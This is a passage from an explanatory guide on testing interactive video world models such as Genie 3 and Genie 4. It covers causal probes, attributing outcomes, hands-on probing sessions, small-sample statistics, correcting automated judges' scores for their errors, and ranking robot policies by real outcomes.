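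The interaction also makes the average effect of the punch depend on how often B retreats. The average is 35 points if B retreats in half of the rollouts, but 0.1 × 65 + 0.9 × 5 = 11 points if B retreats in 90% of them. Anyone comparing two models by their average effects therefore has to use the same mix of actions for both.

Without a punch, B falls in 15% of rollouts when standing still, although in most fighting games an untouched fighter stays up. Some of the 80 falls that follow a punch might therefore have happened anyway. If all 15 rollouts that end in a fall without the punch would also have ended in one with it, the punch made the difference in 65 of the 80 falls. If none of them would have, it made the difference in all 80. Reusing the same seeds can narrow this range for the model itself, subject to the reservations about shared seeds that apply to any paired test.

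To check for binding errors, the tester can swap the roles in the same set-up so that B punches and A stays put. If the fighters are equally strong, A should now fall in about 80% of rollouts. If B still falls most of the time, the model may be applying the command to the wrong fighter, or it may predict that the fighter on that side will lose regardless of who punches. The tester can usually tell which by watching who throws the punch.

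As in any paired test, the main result should include rollouts where A never visibly punches. The tester can report separately how often the punch appeared and how often it landed.

### Dividing an outcome between two actions

A tester may also want to know how much each action contributed to the result, for example to divide a reward between two agents. One common method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. The tester starts from a baseline, introduces the actions one at a time in every possible order, and averages how much each action changes the result.

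In the passive baseline, where A idles and B retreats, B falls in 5% of rollouts. When A punches and B stays, B falls in 80% of rollouts, and the tester wants to explain the increase.

| Order | The punch adds | Staying adds |
|---|---|---|
| Punch first, then staying | 10 − 5 = 5 | 80 − 10 = 70 |
| Staying first, then punch | 80 − 15 = 65 | 15 − 5 = 10 |
| Average | 35 | 40 |

The shares add up to 75 points, the whole rise from 5% to 80%. Oddly, B's decision to stay gets a larger share than A's punch, because staying adds 10 points alone, the punch adds 5 points alone, and the method splits the 60-point interaction equally. The equal split is a convention, and nothing in the videos supports it.

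The shares also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is A idling while B stays, the punch gets all 65 points, because B does the same thing in both cases. If the baseline is A punching while B retreats, staying gets all 70 points. All of these answers come from the same four percentages. The choice of baseline reflects what someone regards as normal behaviour, so a tester should choose it before seeing the results and publish the full table along with the shares.

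The number of cases to test grows quickly with the number of characters. Seven players with two possible actions each have 128 combinations of actions, and there are 5,040 orders in which to introduce those actions. In practice, a tester would have to sample from these or focus on the players close enough to affect the outcome.

### When removing the cause changes nothing

Percentages describe what punches tend to do, but they don't establish why B fell in one particular video. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) calls the general question type causality and the question about a particular event actual causality. The usual test for an actual cause, also common in law, is whether the outcome would have happened but for the action. A paired test relies on the same idea, since it removes the punch to see whether the outcome changes.

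The but-for test can give the wrong answer when there is a backup cause. In a standard example that Halpern discusses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so the but-for test implies that Suzy's throw was not a cause. Philosophers call this pre-emption. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes it as a case in which either of two routes could have produced the outcome, but one prevented the other from operating. In over-determination, both routes operate, as when two rocks hit the bottle at the same instant and either would have been enough to shatter it.

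In a fight between three characters, A and C may both punch B. A's fist lands first, B falls, and C's fist misses. Without A's punch, C's would have landed and B would have fallen half a second later. A judge who only checks whether B falls will see no difference between the videos with and without A's punch, and may wrongly conclude that the model ignored A's command.

Halpern and Pearl proposed a more careful definition in *Causes and Explanations*, which they first published in 2001. It represents the situation as a set of equations. For the fight, these could be:

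- A hits = A punches
- C hits = C punches, unless A hits first
- B falls = A hits or C hits

In Halpern's simplified 2015 version, we remove the suspected cause and may freeze any other variables at their actual values. In the actual fight, C did not hit B. If we freeze that fact and remove A's punch, B stays up, so A's punch was a cause. If we remove C's punch instead, A still hits B and B falls whatever other facts we freeze, so C's punch was not a cause.

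If both punches land at the same time, holding fixed the fact that C hit B doesn't show that A's punch was a cause by itself, because B would still fall without it. B stays up only if both punches are removed, so under the 2015 definition the two punches together are the cause and each is part of it. The original definition also allows us to suppose that C never punched, which makes A's punch a cause by itself. C's punch is a cause by itself for the same reason.

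Researchers haven't agreed on a definition. Halpern writes that there is no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and that one can at best show that it is useful. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues that the two main theories in this tradition violate a reasonable principle about such cases. The 2026 framework lists several later refinements, including a 2025 extension to systems with an element of chance, which would suit generative models better. Under all of these definitions, the practical lesson for a tester is that removing one action at a time can be misleading, because they all exist partly to handle cases where it is.

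A video model has no "C hits" variable to hold fixed, so the tester has to use the commands and the timing. The invented times below show what a correct model might generate when A's punch lands first.

| Commands | What should happen to B |
|---|---|
| A and C both punch | Falls after 0.4 seconds |
| Only A punches | Falls after 0.4 seconds |
| Only C punches | Falls after 0.9 seconds, perhaps in another direction |
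| Neither punches | Stays up |

The case without punches shows whether the punches matter. If they do, the times of the falls show which punch brought B down. If B falls after 0.4 seconds in every case, including the one without punches, the model is generating the fall regardless of the commands. The judge should therefore score the time and direction of the fall as well as whether it happened.

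### When the other characters react

The tester controlled all the fighters in these examples. In traffic, a tester usually controls one car, and the other drivers respond to it.

Suppose a blue car and a white car are travelling at 50 km/h, with the white car 15 metres behind. The blue car brakes hard, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, and stops after about 14 metres. If the white car's controls stay as they were, it hits the blue car about two seconds after the braking begins. If its driver brakes equally hard after a delay, each second of delay shortens the final gap by 13.9 metres. The white car stops about 1 metre short if the driver reacts after 1 second, but hits the blue car if the driver takes 1.2 seconds.

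The tester can therefore ask two different questions about the same braking:

p(crash | do(blue brakes), do(white keeps its controls))

p(crash | do(blue brakes))

The answer to the first depends only on how the cars move, and here it should be 100%. The second lets the white car's driver react, so it also depends on how quickly the model makes drivers brake:

p(crash | do(blue brakes)) = sum over reactions of p(reaction | do(blue brakes)) × p(crash | do(blue brakes), do(reaction))

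If the white car crashes in 20% of rollouts, the model may have the physics right and show a fifth of drivers reacting too late. Or it may show drivers who react very quickly in cars whose brakes are too weak. A tester can't tell which from the overall crash rate, but can find out by setting the white car's controls directly, especially if they try several braking delays. The car should avoid the crash if it brakes after 0.8 seconds, but not if it brakes after 1.4 seconds.

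Holding other characters' actions fixed is best for testing physics and action binding over a few seconds. After that it becomes unrealistic, because the white car keeps following commands that made sense only while the road ahead was clear. Judging how a driving policy would do in real traffic requires letting the other characters react, but their reactions then need checking against those of real drivers.

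Many models allow only one of these tests. Hu and colleagues note that most existing world models, including those for driving, take one agent's controls and treat all other agents as part of the environment. A tester can't fix the white car's controls in such a model, because it has no input for them.

Hu and colleagues' Rocket League model can simulate a match with or without an opponent's recorded commands. During training, the researchers randomly hid some players' commands, so the model learned to drive those cars itself. A tester could run the same match both ways and compare the results to see how much an outcome depends on the opponent's reactions.

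Those reactions would be a bot's, however, because the same program drove every car in the 10,000 hours of training data. The bot performs about 390 actions per minute, while people play more slowly and much less evenly. A strategy that works against the model's drivers might therefore fail against people. Street footage poses a similar problem if most of the recorded drivers are courteous, since a policy that cuts in sharply may look safe in the model because the other drivers give way.

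Reactions can also have the wrong cause. A model may stop the white car at a red light whether or not the blue car ahead brakes, just as it may stop the blue car there whether or not the user brakes. To check, the tester can make the blue car brake on an open road with no light or hazard in view. The white car should slow down after a short delay. If it keeps going, the model may have learned to make it react to the light instead of the car in front. If it begins to slow before the blue car does, it can't be reacting to the blue car.

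## Probing an interactive model by hand

Anyone with access to an interactive world model can test it with a keyboard and a notebook. Several people did this in August 2025, when Google DeepMind first let outsiders try Genie 3, and they reported specific failures. Measuring how often such failures occur requires a planned session with repeated attempts.

### What people found when they used Genie 3

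Tejas Kulkarni, who spent a day with Genie 3 at DeepMind's invitation, posted an often-quoted list of its failures (mirrored at bird.makeup). Kulkarni tried towers of blocks, a classic psychology experiment on intuitive physics, and saw "obvious failure cases". One-on-one combat games did not work. Genie 3 also failed at long instructions and simple game logic, such as collecting keys, going to a door and unlocking it.

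These tasks make different demands on a model. In a tower of blocks, nearly everything that matters is visible. In a fight, the model also has to work out whose action did what. Whether a player has a key depends on something that happened earlier and may no longer be on the screen. Kulkarni doesn't describe how the towers failed or how many attempts there were, so the list is useful for deciding where to look for failures, but not for estimating how common they are. Kulkarni was also convinced that Genie 3 had learned some physics without an underlying engine, and found that objects stayed roughly the same after being blocked from view.

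*Genie 3 and the future of neural game engines* (Togelius, 2025) describes another session by invitation. Racing and platform games worked but had odd artefacts, which were more common in less familiar scenes. The controls lagged, which DeepMind blamed on the infrastructure serving the model rather than on the model. Small changes to a prompt often changed something other than what Togelius intended.

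In early 2026, Google offered Genie 3 to paying subscribers in the United States through a web prototype called Project Genie. Jay Peters of The Verge, who had early access according to Kotaku, made playable imitations of Nintendo games, including one with a working paraglider. PC Gamer quotes The Verge as calling the result "much worse than an actual handcrafted video game" and adds that one demo lost its continuity. A later column, *Ai video game worlds project genie*, which a mirror site attributes to The Verge Today, calls the physics "sloppy" and says the worlds were silent.

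A tester at Stanford's Starling Lab (2026) started from a photograph and found that Genie 3 invented spaces the camera had never seen. The tester could tell these spaces were invented only from knowing the original photograph.

Google's own descriptions largely agree with these accounts. The launch page, *Project Genie*, warns that worlds may not follow real-world physics and that characters can be hard to control. The help page, *Get started with Project Genie*, lists slow controls, characters that run backwards and pictures that get darker over time.

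### Which failures persist in Genie 4

Gangwar reported at Genie 4's launch in October 2026 that only selected testers could use it. Much of the early comment therefore came from people who had only watched Google's videos. Three weeks later, Rivas and Kumar (2026) announced in *Genie 4 is now available* that eligible Google AI Ultra subscribers could use it too.

*Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) collects several observations of this kind. Viewers saw a second castle appear during a dragon flight and a square tower become round within about eleven seconds. In another video, a motorcyclist gained a helmet, although Google's prompt had asked for a rider without one. Perhaps most riders in the training footage wear helmets, and the model reverted to that pattern.

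Other people can check these observations because they refer to particular moments in public videos. But Google shortened its sequences, so a viewer can't always rule out a cut. Nobody outside the company knows how many attempts each video took, either. Popular AI also points to an early-access demonstration by Tim Simmons of Theoretically Media, which explores scale, consistency and the limits of interaction.

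Genie 4 adds sound. DeepMind and viewers both report that objects still change or disappear. DeepMind also still lists interactions among independent characters as an open problem, so there is little reason to expect that combat now works reliably.

None of these accounts of Genie 4 repeats Kulkarni's tests. The key-and-door test may be the most likely to have improved, because Gemini now divides a goal into steps and checks whether each one succeeded. The tower results are harder to predict, because a stack of blocks depends on complex interactions and spatial accuracy, both of which Popular AI lists among DeepMind's open problems. Subscribers can now use Genie 4, so many people could run these tests in an afternoon to find out.

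### Preparing a one-hour session

It helps to build the scene in real life first. Three toy blocks stacked on a table and a toy car 30 centimetres in front of them are enough. Pushing the real car into the bottom block ten times shows what should happen and how much the result varies. A photograph taken just before a push can then serve as the model's starting image. It should show everything that matters, since the model will make up whatever lies outside it. Genie 3's first testers couldn't start from a photograph because the model accepted only text at the time, according to TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3* (2025).

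Without a photograph, the tester can adapt one of Google's sample prompts, such as the Google Labs prompt for a workbench scattered with alphabet blocks and other "passive physics objects", which are distinct from the player's character. A poor prompt can also cause a failure, so it is sensible to follow Google's advice. *Create new worlds in Project Genie with these 4 tips* recommends short, direct statements and an image with the character in the centre.

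The session itself can follow six steps:

1. Write down the prediction before starting, including what will count as a failure. "The two upper blocks fall within a second of contact" is specific enough, but "the physics looks right" isn't.
2. Use two or three practice runs to learn what the keys do. The jump key, for example, can produce different actions in different worlds, as Togelius found.
3. Restart from the same image or prompt for every run.
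4. Change one action and nothing else. A different key press is better than a different prompt, because new wording may alter the whole scene.
5. Run each action at least five times, and alternate the actions so that a slow server or an update doesn't affect only one of them.
6. Record every attempt, including the boring ones and the ones where the car misses.

A video downloaded from Project Genie may not show when the tester pressed each key, so a screen recorder that displays key presses is more useful.

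Some runs will start badly, for instance because the model has drawn two blocks instead of three. The tester can exclude these, but only for a reason written down in advance and visible before the action begins. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to dismiss a run as invalid because its result was strange. The tester should report the number of excluded runs with the final count.

In an hour, a tester can do about 20 runs in the version of Project Genie that Google describes. Each run gives the user 30 seconds to set up a world and 60 seconds to explore it, but takes at least two minutes with loading and notes. There may also be a queue, and preparation takes ten minutes. It is usually best to use all 20 runs on a single scene, with five runs for each of four actions. One of the four is doing nothing. Its five runs are spread through the hour and compared with the other three actions, which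 might be hitting the tower, driving past it and stopping just in front of it.

### Seven things to try

Most of the probes below use the toy car. They need only movement keys and a camera control, except the last, which also needs a typed prompt. Making five attempts and five comparison runs for every probe would take up to 70 runs, or well over two hours, so the tester has to choose which probes to run.

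| Probe | Pass | Failure | Innocent explanation to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Support and collision.** Drive into the bottom block of a tower. | The upper blocks fall after the car hits the bottom one. | The car passes through the block, or the upper blocks hang in the air. | Input lag made the car stop short, or it hit the block too gently. |
| **Containment.** Push an open box with a ball in it. | The ball moves with the box. | The ball passes through the side or stays behind in mid-air. | The car can't push anything in this world, or the side of the box hides the ball. |
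| **Hidden objects.** Turn away from a red ball for ten seconds, then turn back. | The same ball is in the same place. | The ball is gone, has changed colour or has a twin. | The camera hasn't returned to the same direction. |
| **Irreversible change.** Drive through a sandcastle, leave and come back. | The castle is still in ruins. | The castle is whole again. | The model has lost its memory of the whole area, not just of the damage. |
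| **Delayed effect.** Collect a key, then drive to a locked door. In the comparison runs, skip the key. | The door opens only after the car has collected the key. | The door opens in both cases. | The car missed the key, or the door never looked locked. |
| **Doing nothing.** Press no keys for 20 seconds in front of the tower. | The car and the tower stay where they are. | The tower falls or the car drives off. | The prompt asked for wind or movement, or an earlier key press arrived late. |
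| **Two characters at once.** Drive left while a typed prompt tells a second car to turn right. | Each car makes its own turn. | Both cars turn the same way, or they swap turns. | The prompt took effect late, or the model doesn't support this action. |

The tester can measure lag in a practice run by counting the frames between a key press and the car's first movement. At 24 frames per second, a 12-frame lag is half a second. For collisions, the tester should time the fall from the moment of contact in the video rather than from the key press. Since lag can only delay the car, it can't explain a tower that falls before the car arrives.

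When an action fails, the tester has to show that it works elsewhere in the world to rule out that the world doesn't support it. If the car can push a single block across the table but goes through the same block when others are on top, the world supports pushing and the failure is real. If the car can't push anything, the run shows only that the controls are limited. The key is a difficult probe for the same reason, since many worlds have no way to pick things up and a door that never opens may mean that the car never had the key. A row of dominoes is a simpler test of delayed effects because it doesn't need an invented rule.

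A row of dominoes in Genie 3 may stop halfway because movement fades throughout the scene. The model's co-lead, Jack Parker-Holder, told speedrun in *Inside Google DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds* that more dynamic scenes tended to work less well and that "the motion tends to reduce". A ball rolling freely nearby is a useful check, because if it also slows down too early, the fault isn't specific to how one domino knocks over the next.

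Memory has improved much since the first playable models. Willison (2024) found that Oasis, an imitation of Minecraft, created a new world whenever the player looked straight up or down. Genie 3 draws on up to a minute of earlier detail, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*. Second-hand reports differ on how long its worlds stay consistent. DeepMind told Togelius that it was typically a few minutes, whereas TechSpot reports that scenes became chaotic after about one minute.

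A tester can check whether the model keeps track of things that are out of view by looking away from an undamaged sandcastle for as long as in the real probe. If the undamaged castle also comes back with a different shape, the model doesn't keep track of them reliably, and the real probe gives little evidence about whether it has learned that crushed sand stays crushed. If undamaged castles come back unchanged but castles crushed by the car come back whole, the model is probably redrawing them the way sandcastles usually look. Both faults matter to someone who wants to train a robot in the model, but only the second is a mistake about what the car did.

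Doing nothing is the easiest probe and often the most revealing. The tower should still be standing after 20 seconds. If it falls in three of five runs, a fall after a collision is weak evidence that the model has learned that collisions make the tower fall. The Rocket League model had this kind of fault. A ball that nobody touched would start to roll towards a goal.

Testing two characters at once takes the most time. To see which input moved which car, the tester needs a small factorial test. Its four combinations of inputs take 20 runs, which fill the whole hour. With Genie 4, a pass is a result for the model and Gemini together, because Gemini may have planned the second car's turn.

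### How much five attempts can show

One clear failure refutes a universal claim. If the car drives through a solid block once, and the tester has ruled out innocent explanations, then solid objects don't always block each other in this model. This matters to a buyer who assumed they did. But DeepMind doesn't claim that Genie 4 is always right, so a single failure doesn't contradict anything the company has said. It is usually more useful to ask how often the failure happens.

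Five attempts answer that question very poorly. If the model fails at a rate f and the runs are independent, the chance of five successes in a row is (1 − f)⁵. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

A model that succeeds in all five attempts could still fail up to about 45% of the time, based on a one-sided 95% confidence bound. Ten successes in a row lower the bound to 26%, and 20 lower it to 14%. It takes 59 to get below 5% and 299 to get below 1%. All these figures apply only to the scene the tester chose.

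One failure in five attempts is just as vague. The same kind of calculation gives a lower bound of about 1% and an upper bound of about 66% on the failure rate, so the model could be nearly reliable or wrong most of the time.

Comparing two actions can be more informative if the effect is large. Suppose the tower falls in all five runs where the car hits it and in none of the five where the tester does nothing. If the car made no difference, the five falls would be equally likely to occur in any five of the ten runs. There are 252 ways to choose five runs out of ten, so chance would produce this result once in 252 sessions, which is good evidence that hitting the tower makes it fall in this model. If the tower instead fell in four runs with the car and one without, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 10% of the time, and the tester should do more runs before concluding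 that the car has an effect.

### Clips, invitations and replays

These calculations assume that the tester counts every run, and people who post clips seldom do. Suppose a model gets a collision right in 30% of runs. Someone who tries ten times and posts the best attempt will have a correct video to show 97% of the time, because

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

Critics can mislead in the same way. If the model is right in 90% of runs, a critic who tries ten times has a 65% chance of finding at least one failure. A clip of a failure proves that the failure can happen, but readers can't estimate the failure rate from a clip of either a success or a failure unless the person who posted it also gives the number of attempts.

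The developer's choice of testers adds another bias. Kulkarni and Togelius both had invitations, and Peters had early access. DeepMind presumably prefers people who find the technology interesting, and Kulkarni appears to be the same person who later, as a research director at Google, described systems like Genie 4 as "hybrid world models". Their praise, such as Kulkarni's remark that Genie 3 was "truly mind blowing", therefore calls for caution. If anything, their reports of failures are more credible, because they had little to gain from embarrassing their hosts. The bias also affects which tests people run, since most early users are interested in games and few think of tests such as leaving the keyboard alone for 20 seconds and counting how often a tower falls.

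Access for subscribers reduces this problem, but a public service can change without notice. PC Gamer reports that Genie 3 stopped accepting prompts to recreate *Super Mario 64* before The Verge had published its article. So a tester should record the date and the model's name with every run, and repeat a few old runs before comparing results from different weeks.

The hardest limitation to work around is that restarting a world may not reproduce its starting state. Project Genie lets a user "revisit" a world by generating it again from the same prompts, and Google warns that this "can generate different results". The second time, the blocks may look a little heavier or sit closer to the edge of the table. Any difference between two runs may therefore come from the starting state rather than the action. Using a fixed starting image reduces this problem, but details that the image doesn't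 determine can still vary.

Repeated runs average out such differences, so a session can still show that hitting towers tends to make them fall. To find out whether one particular tower would have stayed up if the car had missed, a tester would need to save the model's exact state, including its random numbers. None of the options Google lists for the end of a session does this.

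## Checking the judge

If a model fails a paired test, it may have got the braking wrong, or the judge may have misread the videos. The judge can be a person, a program that tracks motion, a program that checks fixed rules, or a vision-language model, which takes images or video and answers questions about them in words.

| Judge | What it can detect | What it tends to miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
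| People | Almost any visible error, including ones nobody expected | Small differences in speed or distance, and missing effects if nobody asks about them | Minutes per pair of videos |
| Vision-language models | Whether named objects and events appear | Brief events, subtle violations and hidden properties | Little per answer, plus human labels to validate them |
| Object trackers and motion maps | Where and when things move | Why they move, and objects that blur, merge or newly appear | Little per video, but setting the thresholds takes work |
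| Rule checkers | Exact violations, such as an illegal move | Anything outside the rules, and errors in the information they receive | Almost nothing to run, but someone has to write the rules |

### People

Cai and colleagues had 2,871 pairs of videos to judge, each needing ten yes-or-no answers. At five minutes per pair, one person would need about 240 hours. They considered this infeasible, so they used people only to validate an automated judge.

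Human ratings can also miss errors when raters are asked the wrong question. *PhysicsLENS* (Milkey, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) collected human ratings of 439 robot clips from four video generators. For 119 clips, the prompt stated a property that the starting frame didn't show, such as tea as thick as molasses. Raters found 47 of these clips mostly or fully plausible, but 34 of the 47 ignored the stated property. In one, the tea poured like water and the clip got the highest plausibility rating. MAGI, the generator whose clips were rated most plausible on average, completed only 6.7% of these tasks, partly because its robot often hardly moved. It is therefore much better to ask raters whether the tea pours slowly than whether the clip looks right.

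### Vision-language models

*TRAVL* (2025) tested vision-language models on 150 generated videos with implausible events and 150 real ones. Some models scored well on the real videos only because they called nearly every video plausible, so they missed almost all of the implausible events. Specialised training raised one model's score on the implausible videos by 18.7 points more than ordinary fine-tuning did.

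The wording of the question matters for these models too. Milkey and colleagues compared the judgments of ten openly available models with those of their human raters, using AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5. When asked directly whether a clip was plausible, the models averaged 0.53. Asking about specific errors, such as objects that vanish or pass through one another, raised the scores of eight of the ten. The best, Qwen3-VL-32B, rose from 0.55 to 0.75 on clips without a hidden property.

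The same model scored only 0.57 on whether a clip showed the stated hidden property. Adding measurements of motion raised the average for the ten models from 0.57 to 0.70. But a method that ignored the clip and used only its generator's average human rating scored 0.68. The combined judge may therefore have learned mostly which generators are better, rather than how to tell whether the tea in a particular clip was thick. The study didn't include commercial models such as Gemini, which may do better.

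These judges also received only eight frames per clip. Spread over five seconds, the frames are about 0.7 seconds apart. A dropped object can fall 2.5 metres in that time, so a collision can easily happen between two frames.

### Trackers and motion maps

*A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* found that vision-language models could report duplicated or missing objects that weren't there. It therefore used a program to check whether objects stay intact, by outlining each object in the first frame and following it. A program like this gives the same answer every time, and a tester can look up the measurement behind each answer.

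The program also has blind spots. If it followed only the original objects, it would miss new ones, so the researchers made it search the whole picture again at four points in the video. To avoid false alarms, its main rule for new objects requires at least two extra objects of the same kind in at least two of those searches, so that rule can miss a single extra domino. The program also ignores disappearances close to the edge of the picture, because a ball that disappears there may have rolled out of view.

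Motion maps are simpler still. They record where the picture changes, so they don't show whether a domino fell because a ball hit it or fell by itself at the right moment.

### What the agreement figures mean

Cai and colleagues' judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with human labels on 82.30% of decisions in 421 samples, averaged over the checks. People agreed with each other on 84.03%. This is good evidence that Gemini applied the questions about as consistently as a person would, but weaker evidence that any particular score is accurate, because the researchers didn't report agreement for each check. For example, Gemini passed only about 25% of pairs on the outcome check. If people would pass a similar share, a judge that always answered "fail" would agree with them about 75% of the time on that check.

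*A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* reports agreement by type of question. Its evaluator combines the tracking program with a vision-language model that can zoom in and compare frames. The evaluator agreed with an independent human reviewer on 89 of 100 questions.

| Type of question | Matches with the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Outcome and ending | 20 of 20 |
| Direct causal link | 19 of 20 |
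| Whether an event occurs | 17 of 20 |
| Whether objects and scene stay consistent | 17 of 20 |
| Order of events | 16 of 20 |

With only 20 questions of each type, 16 agreements are compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%. There was also only one reviewer, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed. The evaluation took more than 54,000 sessions, because the vision-language model handled 672 questions for each of nine models and three kinds of prompt, with three votes each.

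### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

Two numbers describe a judge that answers pass or fail. Sensitivity is the share of truly correct results that it passes, and specificity is the share of truly wrong results that it fails. The observed pass rate mixes correct passes with false ones:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

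true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have long used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to correct the results of imperfect medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains how to estimate the two inputs from examples with known answers.

The judge's errors don't cancel out. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of correct ones. A model that was never right would score 30%, and one that was always right would score 90%. This judge overrates every model whose true accuracy is below 75%, and it overrates the least accurate models the most.

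In Cai and colleagues' study, the judge passed 40.4% of outcomes when the force of an action changed and 14.2% when surface friction changed. The study reports only overall agreement, so we assume the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 82%. Other pairs of values with the same average give very different results.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | True rate if 40.4% observed | True rate if 14.2% observed |
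|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 82% | 35.0% | −5.9% |
| 70% | 94% | 53.8% | 12.8% |
| 94% | 70% | 16.3% | −24.7% |

A negative rate is impossible. A judge that wrongly passed 18% of failures would produce a pass rate of about 18% even if no model ever got friction right. Unless the observed pass rate was low by chance, the judge's specificity for friction must therefore have been at least 85.8%. One model, Cosmos-Predict2, passed none of its 30 friction pairs, which would happen only about 0.3% of the time if the specificity were 82%.

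The judge also seems to have been strict, since its instructions require flawless execution and a failing grade for any single violation. If this led it to reject many correct results, the models did better than the published scores suggest.

Some of the disagreement may also come from errors in the human labels. If people and Gemini made mistakes independently, and each was as likely to misjudge a correct result as a wrong one, the two agreement figures would imply that a person was right about 91% of the time and Gemini about 89%. The corrected rates would then be roughly 38% for force and 4% for friction. If people and Gemini tended to make the same mistakes, both would be less accurate than this.

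The formula also makes a result less precise. When sensitivity and specificity are both 82%, it divides by 0.64, which makes the confidence interval more than one and a half times as wide, even before allowing for uncertainty about those two figures. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to include that uncertainty. It measured a language model's sensitivity (87.1%) and specificity (96.8%) on 164 pairs of items from paper reviews, then repeatedly resampled both those figures and the papers. It set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below the judge's false positive rate of 3.2%.

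A more serious problem is a judge that is more accurate on some models than others. Suppose it passes 82% of correct results from models A and B, but also 10% of A's failures and 20% of B's, perhaps because B's videos are sharper. If A scores 30% and B scores 33%, their true success rates are about 28% and 21%, so the worse model has the higher score. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that applying one shared correction to different models can reverse a comparison in this way. To rank models, a tester therefore needs labelled examples from each of them.

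### When the judge repeats the generator's mistakes

A judge can have good average accuracy and still fail on the same cases as the generator. If both have learned that a gripper near a cup usually picks it up, the generator may show a false success and the judge may accept it. Asking the same judge three times doesn't solve this. For a judge that is wrong 18% of the time, taking the majority of three votes lowers the error rate to about 9% if its errors are independent, but leaves it at 18% if it makes the same mistake every time.

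Using related models increases this risk. Cai and colleagues used a Google model to judge Google's Veo 3.1 and its competitors. Veo came second to xAI's Grok Imagine, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, but rescoring a sample with another company's model would be a better check. Rao recommends Gemini 4 Argon both for steering video world models and for labelling a robot's progress, so a developer could easily end up using one model for both, as in Genie 4's caption loop.

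*PhyMetric* (2026) tests for one form of circularity. Its judges can receive written guidance about the physics of a scene, which might help a judge only because the same model wrote it. The researchers therefore tested three judges with guidance from four other language models, and with no guidance. If a judge improves only with guidance from its own model family, the improvement is suspect.

A rule checker avoids some of these problems. In a DeepMind demonstration described by Leiphone, a simulated humanoid robot plays a board game similar to draughts. A short program can check whether each move is legal and who has won, without relying on expectations about what robots usually do.

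But the program needs the correct position of every piece. Suppose a second piece shifts by one square while the robot's arm hides it. If the program reads the board from the generated video before each move, it treats the new position as the starting point and misses the error. It should instead keep its own record of the board, update it with each move, and then compare it with the video. This comparison doesn't show whether the hand moved the piece or the piece slid by itself, so a tracker or a person needs to check that the hand touched it.

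A liquid transfer is harder to judge. If a pipette is supposed to add 50 microlitres of clear liquid to a well, the video may look the same whether or not any liquid comes out. In that case, a better vision-language model won't help. In a real laboratory, someone could weigh the plate, which should be about 50 milligrams heavier if the liquid is water, but a generated plate can't be weighed. The tester can instead ask for coloured liquid and a close view from the side, or rely on a physics engine.

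### Minimum practice

Four precautions are worth taking even in a small study.

1. Hide which video is which. Cai and colleagues gave their judge both prompts and told it what each video should show, so it knew the expected answer. A tester can instead ask, "In which video does the car stop sooner?", and let a program compare the answer with the prompts. The tester should also hide the generator's name and repeat some pairs in the opposite order.
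2. Plant known failures among the real pairs. Two copies of one video should never pass as hard and gentle braking. Harder cases can come from a simulator, or from generated videos that several people have checked, because a judge that catches only obvious failures will seem more reliable than it is. Estimating a specificity of around 86% to within 5 points takes about 185 failures. The tester needs known successes as well, to measure sensitivity.
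3. Report agreement for each question. The report should give the judge's false passes and false failures separately, along with how often people agreed with each other. An average can hide a judge that is excellent at spotting missing vans and poor at comparing stopping distances.
4. Allow "cannot tell". If a judge marks 100 liquid transfers as 40 successes, 45 failures and 15 unclear cases, then even if all its definite answers are right, the success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 55%. Forcing it to guess would produce a single figure and hide the fact that the camera angle was unsuitable for the test.

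## Testing the model by the decisions it supports

Suppose a robotics company has eight versions of a control policy but time to test only two on real robots, so it uses a world model to choose them. The choice is good if those two perform best in reality, even if some of the generated videos contain mistakes. The company can check the choice against real outcomes, which tests the model more directly than any score for the videos.

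How accurate the model has to be depends on the decision. To rank policies, it only has to give better policies higher scores. Predicting success rates, for example to decide whether a robot is reliable enough to sell, requires the scores themselves to be accurate. Training a policy or planning inside the model is the most demanding use, because the search for high scores leads to actions that no earlier policy took, and the model has to be right about those as well.

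### A perfect ranking with every estimate wrong

The invented figures below show how far ranking and prediction can come apart.

| Policy | Success in reality | Success in the model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 95% | 15 points |
| B | 60% | 85% | 25 points |
| C | 40% | 75% | 35 points |

The ranking is perfect, and so is the Pearson correlation (r), which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. A company that only wants the best of the three can safely choose A. But the model would lead a company that accepts at most 10 failures in 100 attempts to approve A, which actually fails 20 times in 100.

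Because the points lie on a line, the company could correct the scores after testing all three policies on real robots:

real success = 2 × success in the model − 110

This correction works for policies A, B and C because the line was fitted to them. But a new policy that succeeds 50% of the time in the model would get a corrected success rate of −10%.

With so few policies, a perfect ranking may also be luck. Random guessing puts three policies in the right order one time in six, but eight policies only one time in 40,320. The real success rates are uncertain too. After 20 real trials of each policy, the 95% interval for the difference between A and B would be about 20 percentage points plus or minus 28, so even the real trials might produce the wrong order.

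Some studies also report the mean maximum rank violation, which penalises a wrong order more heavily when the policies' real performance differs more. For each policy, it takes the largest real performance gap between that policy and any other that the model ranks in the wrong order relative to it. It then averages these gaps over all the policies. If the model swapped A and B but placed C correctly, the result would be (0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/3, or about 0.13.

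### Comparisons with real robots

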